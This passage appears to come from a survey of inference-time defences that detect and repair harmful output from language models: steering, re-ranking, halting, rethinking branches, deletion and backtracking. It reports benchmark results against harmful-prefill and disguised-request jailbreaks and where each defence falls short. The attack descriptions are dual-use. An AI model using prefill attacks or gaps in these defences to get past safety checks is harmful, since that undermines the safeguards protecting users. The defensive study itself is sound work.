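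Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, apply the same idea to models that accept images as well as text. They also add a steering vector to the hidden state at the end of the prompt when their probe classifies the input as harmful. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful image prompts and harmful text prompts, and its purpose is to extend the model's caution about text to images. (As printed, the formula pushes in the opposite direction, which may be an error in the notation.)

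The two parts worked best together. The table shows attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests that use images.

| Defence | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 2.7% |
| Prompt steering only | 35.1% | 2.5% |
| Re-ranking only | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Both | 30.4% | 0.7% |

The researchers suggest this happens because steering the prompt brings safe words into the list and re-ranking then selects them. This fits the figures, although the overall gain on LLaVA was small. On a third model, Qwen2.5-VL, steering or re-ranking alone appeared to achieve most of the improvement, but the averages printed for those versions don't match the figures they should summarise.

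In SafeSteer, Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of decoding steps with re-ranking from 0 to 20 and found that extra steps added little safety. They attribute this to refusals beginning in the first few tokens, after which the model continues in the same direction. In the same models, the hidden states of harmful and harmless answers also became harder to tell apart as generation went on. So although both methods can run at every token, their measured benefit probably comes mostly from the start of the answer. The car example shows that correction is possible after an answer has begun, but that correction came only a few words in.

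### Halting the answer

When the probe fires, the software halts generation and can add a fixed refusal message. The success rate then depends only on the probe, not on whether the model would refuse. Harmful text in the cache has no further effect because the model generates nothing after it.

This makes a large difference for models with weak refusals, such as the DeepSeek reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues tested. Relying on such a model's own refusal would waste much of the probe's accuracy. Mitra's experiments comparing halting with steering are among the withdrawn results.

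The disadvantage of halting is that it ends the answer completely, so a user whose harmless chemistry question triggers a false alarm loses the rest of the answer. Halting also can't recall text that the user has already received, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. This matters less after a long prefill, because the attacker wrote the planted text and gains only the few tokens that the model added.

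### Offering the model a new turn

Any-Depth Alignment has a second version, called rethinking, that needs no trained probe. Like the probe version, it inserts the assistant header in a side branch, but it then lets the model write up to 20 tokens there and searches those tokens for refusal phrases. If it finds one, it returns the refusal to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the branch and the main answer continues.

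After 500-token harmful prefills, undefended Gemma 2 9B refused almost no requests. With rethinking, it refused 90.8% of requests on AdvBench, 85.0% on JailbreakBench, 79.2% on HEx-PHI and 93.6% on StrongREJECT. Rethinking also raised refusal above 95% after prefills of the same length on Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states outside researchers can't read.

These results suggest that harmful text in the cache doesn't always prevent a late refusal. The branch keeps every key and value from the harmful answer, and nothing steers the new tokens. The header changes only the position from which the model continues. Refusals are common at the start of an assistant turn but unlikely in the middle of a sentence. Late steering might therefore work better after an inserted header than in the middle of a sentence, but Kwon's experiments don't test steering combined with a header.

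Rethinking is less accurate than the probe that reads the same header. On Gemma it missed between 6% and 21% of the prefills and flagged 6.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for the probe. The method looks for fixed phrases, so some of the misses may be replies that decline in unusual words. It also takes more compute. A 20-token branch every 100 tokens adds about 20% to the tokens the model generates, and one every 25 tokens adds about 80%.

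### Deleting text and writing it again

The most direct way to deal with harmful text is to delete it. This is technically simple because cache entries depend only on earlier tokens, so the software can drop every entry after a chosen point and continue from there.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) combines deletion with steering. A classifier checks the answer after each token. If it detects a problem, the method deletes a fixed number of the most recent tokens and generates the rest with steering switched on. Steering strength increases with the classifier's score. According to the paper, intervention after detection is "often too late" without this deletion, because it affects only the text still to come.

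The value of s has to cover the delay in detection. In the earlier example, harm begins at token 60 and a heavily smoothed probe detects it at token 75. Going back 10 tokens leaves six harmful ones in place, while going back 16 removes them all. A larger s removes more harmful text when detection is slow but discards more harmless text after a false alarm.

A fixed s of 16 would barely affect a 500-token prefill. For that attack, the software can delete the whole answer, including the planted text, and start again from the prompt. This leaves a plain request, which Kwon's model refused 100 times out of 100. A provider could then still allow prefilling for formatting and for resuming interrupted answers, and remove the planted text only when an alarm goes off.

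Starting again helps less against a disguised request. The prompt is the same, so a model that complied once may well comply again, and one that always picks the most likely token will write the same answer. The second attempt has to differ in some way. Having detected harm late in the first attempt, the defence could steer the second from its first token, where steering works best. Published tests of *Steering When Necessary* would need to include harmful prefills and disguised requests to show how well this works.

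Developers can also train the model to start again by itself. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to write a reset token when its answer has become unsafe, and then to write a safe answer from the beginning. The software removes everything up to and including the reset token from the final output. The unsafe text stays in the model's context during the second attempt, which can help the model avoid repeating the problem. Answers after a reset were almost always safe, so the method allows only one reset per answer.

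As with the inserted header, the harmful text does no apparent damage once the model has a clear point at which to start again. But the model has to produce the reset token itself, and if it doesn't, no external probe will catch the error.

Restarting the whole answer is wasteful when only one phrase is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) gives the example of an answer several pages long with a single toxic sentence. Its method, BSAFE, trains the model to return to any earlier point and replace only the unsafe part. Developers can also set how readily the model backtracks for each safety policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) points out that BSAFE must still rewrite the problematic segment, and proposes a shorter command in which the model names the type of violation and the number of tokens to go back.

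Replacing one phrase works for an insult in an otherwise acceptable story. It works less well when the whole purpose of a request is harmful, because rewording the third step of a weapons recipe to be safer leaves the other steps in place.

### What the user sees and what a false alarm costs

The table compares the responses on the assumption that the user sees each token as soon as the model writes it.

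| Response | Harmful text already shown | Cost of a false alarm | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the remaining tokens | Everything up to the alarm, and more if the steering fails | The rest of a harmless answer may drift or become a refusal | Changes direction partway, and breaks down if the push is too strong |
| Correct towards a safe region | Everything before the corrections take effect | A change to the affected tokens, small if they were near the boundary | Probably continuous if the corrections are small |
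| Re-rank candidate words | Everything before the first safer word | A less likely word, or an unwanted refusal | Grammatical, but may reverse its meaning mid-sentence |
| Halt | Everything up to the alarm | The user loses the rest of the answer | Breaks off, possibly with a fixed message |
| Rethinking branch | Everything up to the successful check | A refusal replaces the rest of the answer | A harmful fragment followed by a fluent refusal |
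| Delete and regenerate | Everything up to the alarm | A delay and a different, possibly steered, passage | Reads as one piece after the deletion |

Buffering a sentence or two of text before showing it changes the second column for every response, but it helps deletion most. The user might see only a short pause and then the corrected answer. Without a buffer, the user may have read or copied the text before the software removes it from the screen. Buffering also improves halting, because the software can discard the unsafe fragment and show only a refusal. It helps steering less, since the model still has to continue from the fragment unless the software also deletes it from the context.

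The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. If it regenerates the passage, the new text can trigger the same alarm, particularly if the subject itself raises the probe's score, as with a long technical discussion. Without a limit on attempts, the system could delete and rewrite the same harmless paragraph indefinitely. Allowing one retry and then halting would limit the delay, but the user would lose any harmless answer that the probe flags twice.

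When a model controls software, none of these repairs, including deleting the text, can undo a command that the system has already run. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest placing a header check immediately before each action. Because the check is timed by the actions rather than by a fixed number of tokens, the system can wait for the result before it runs the command.
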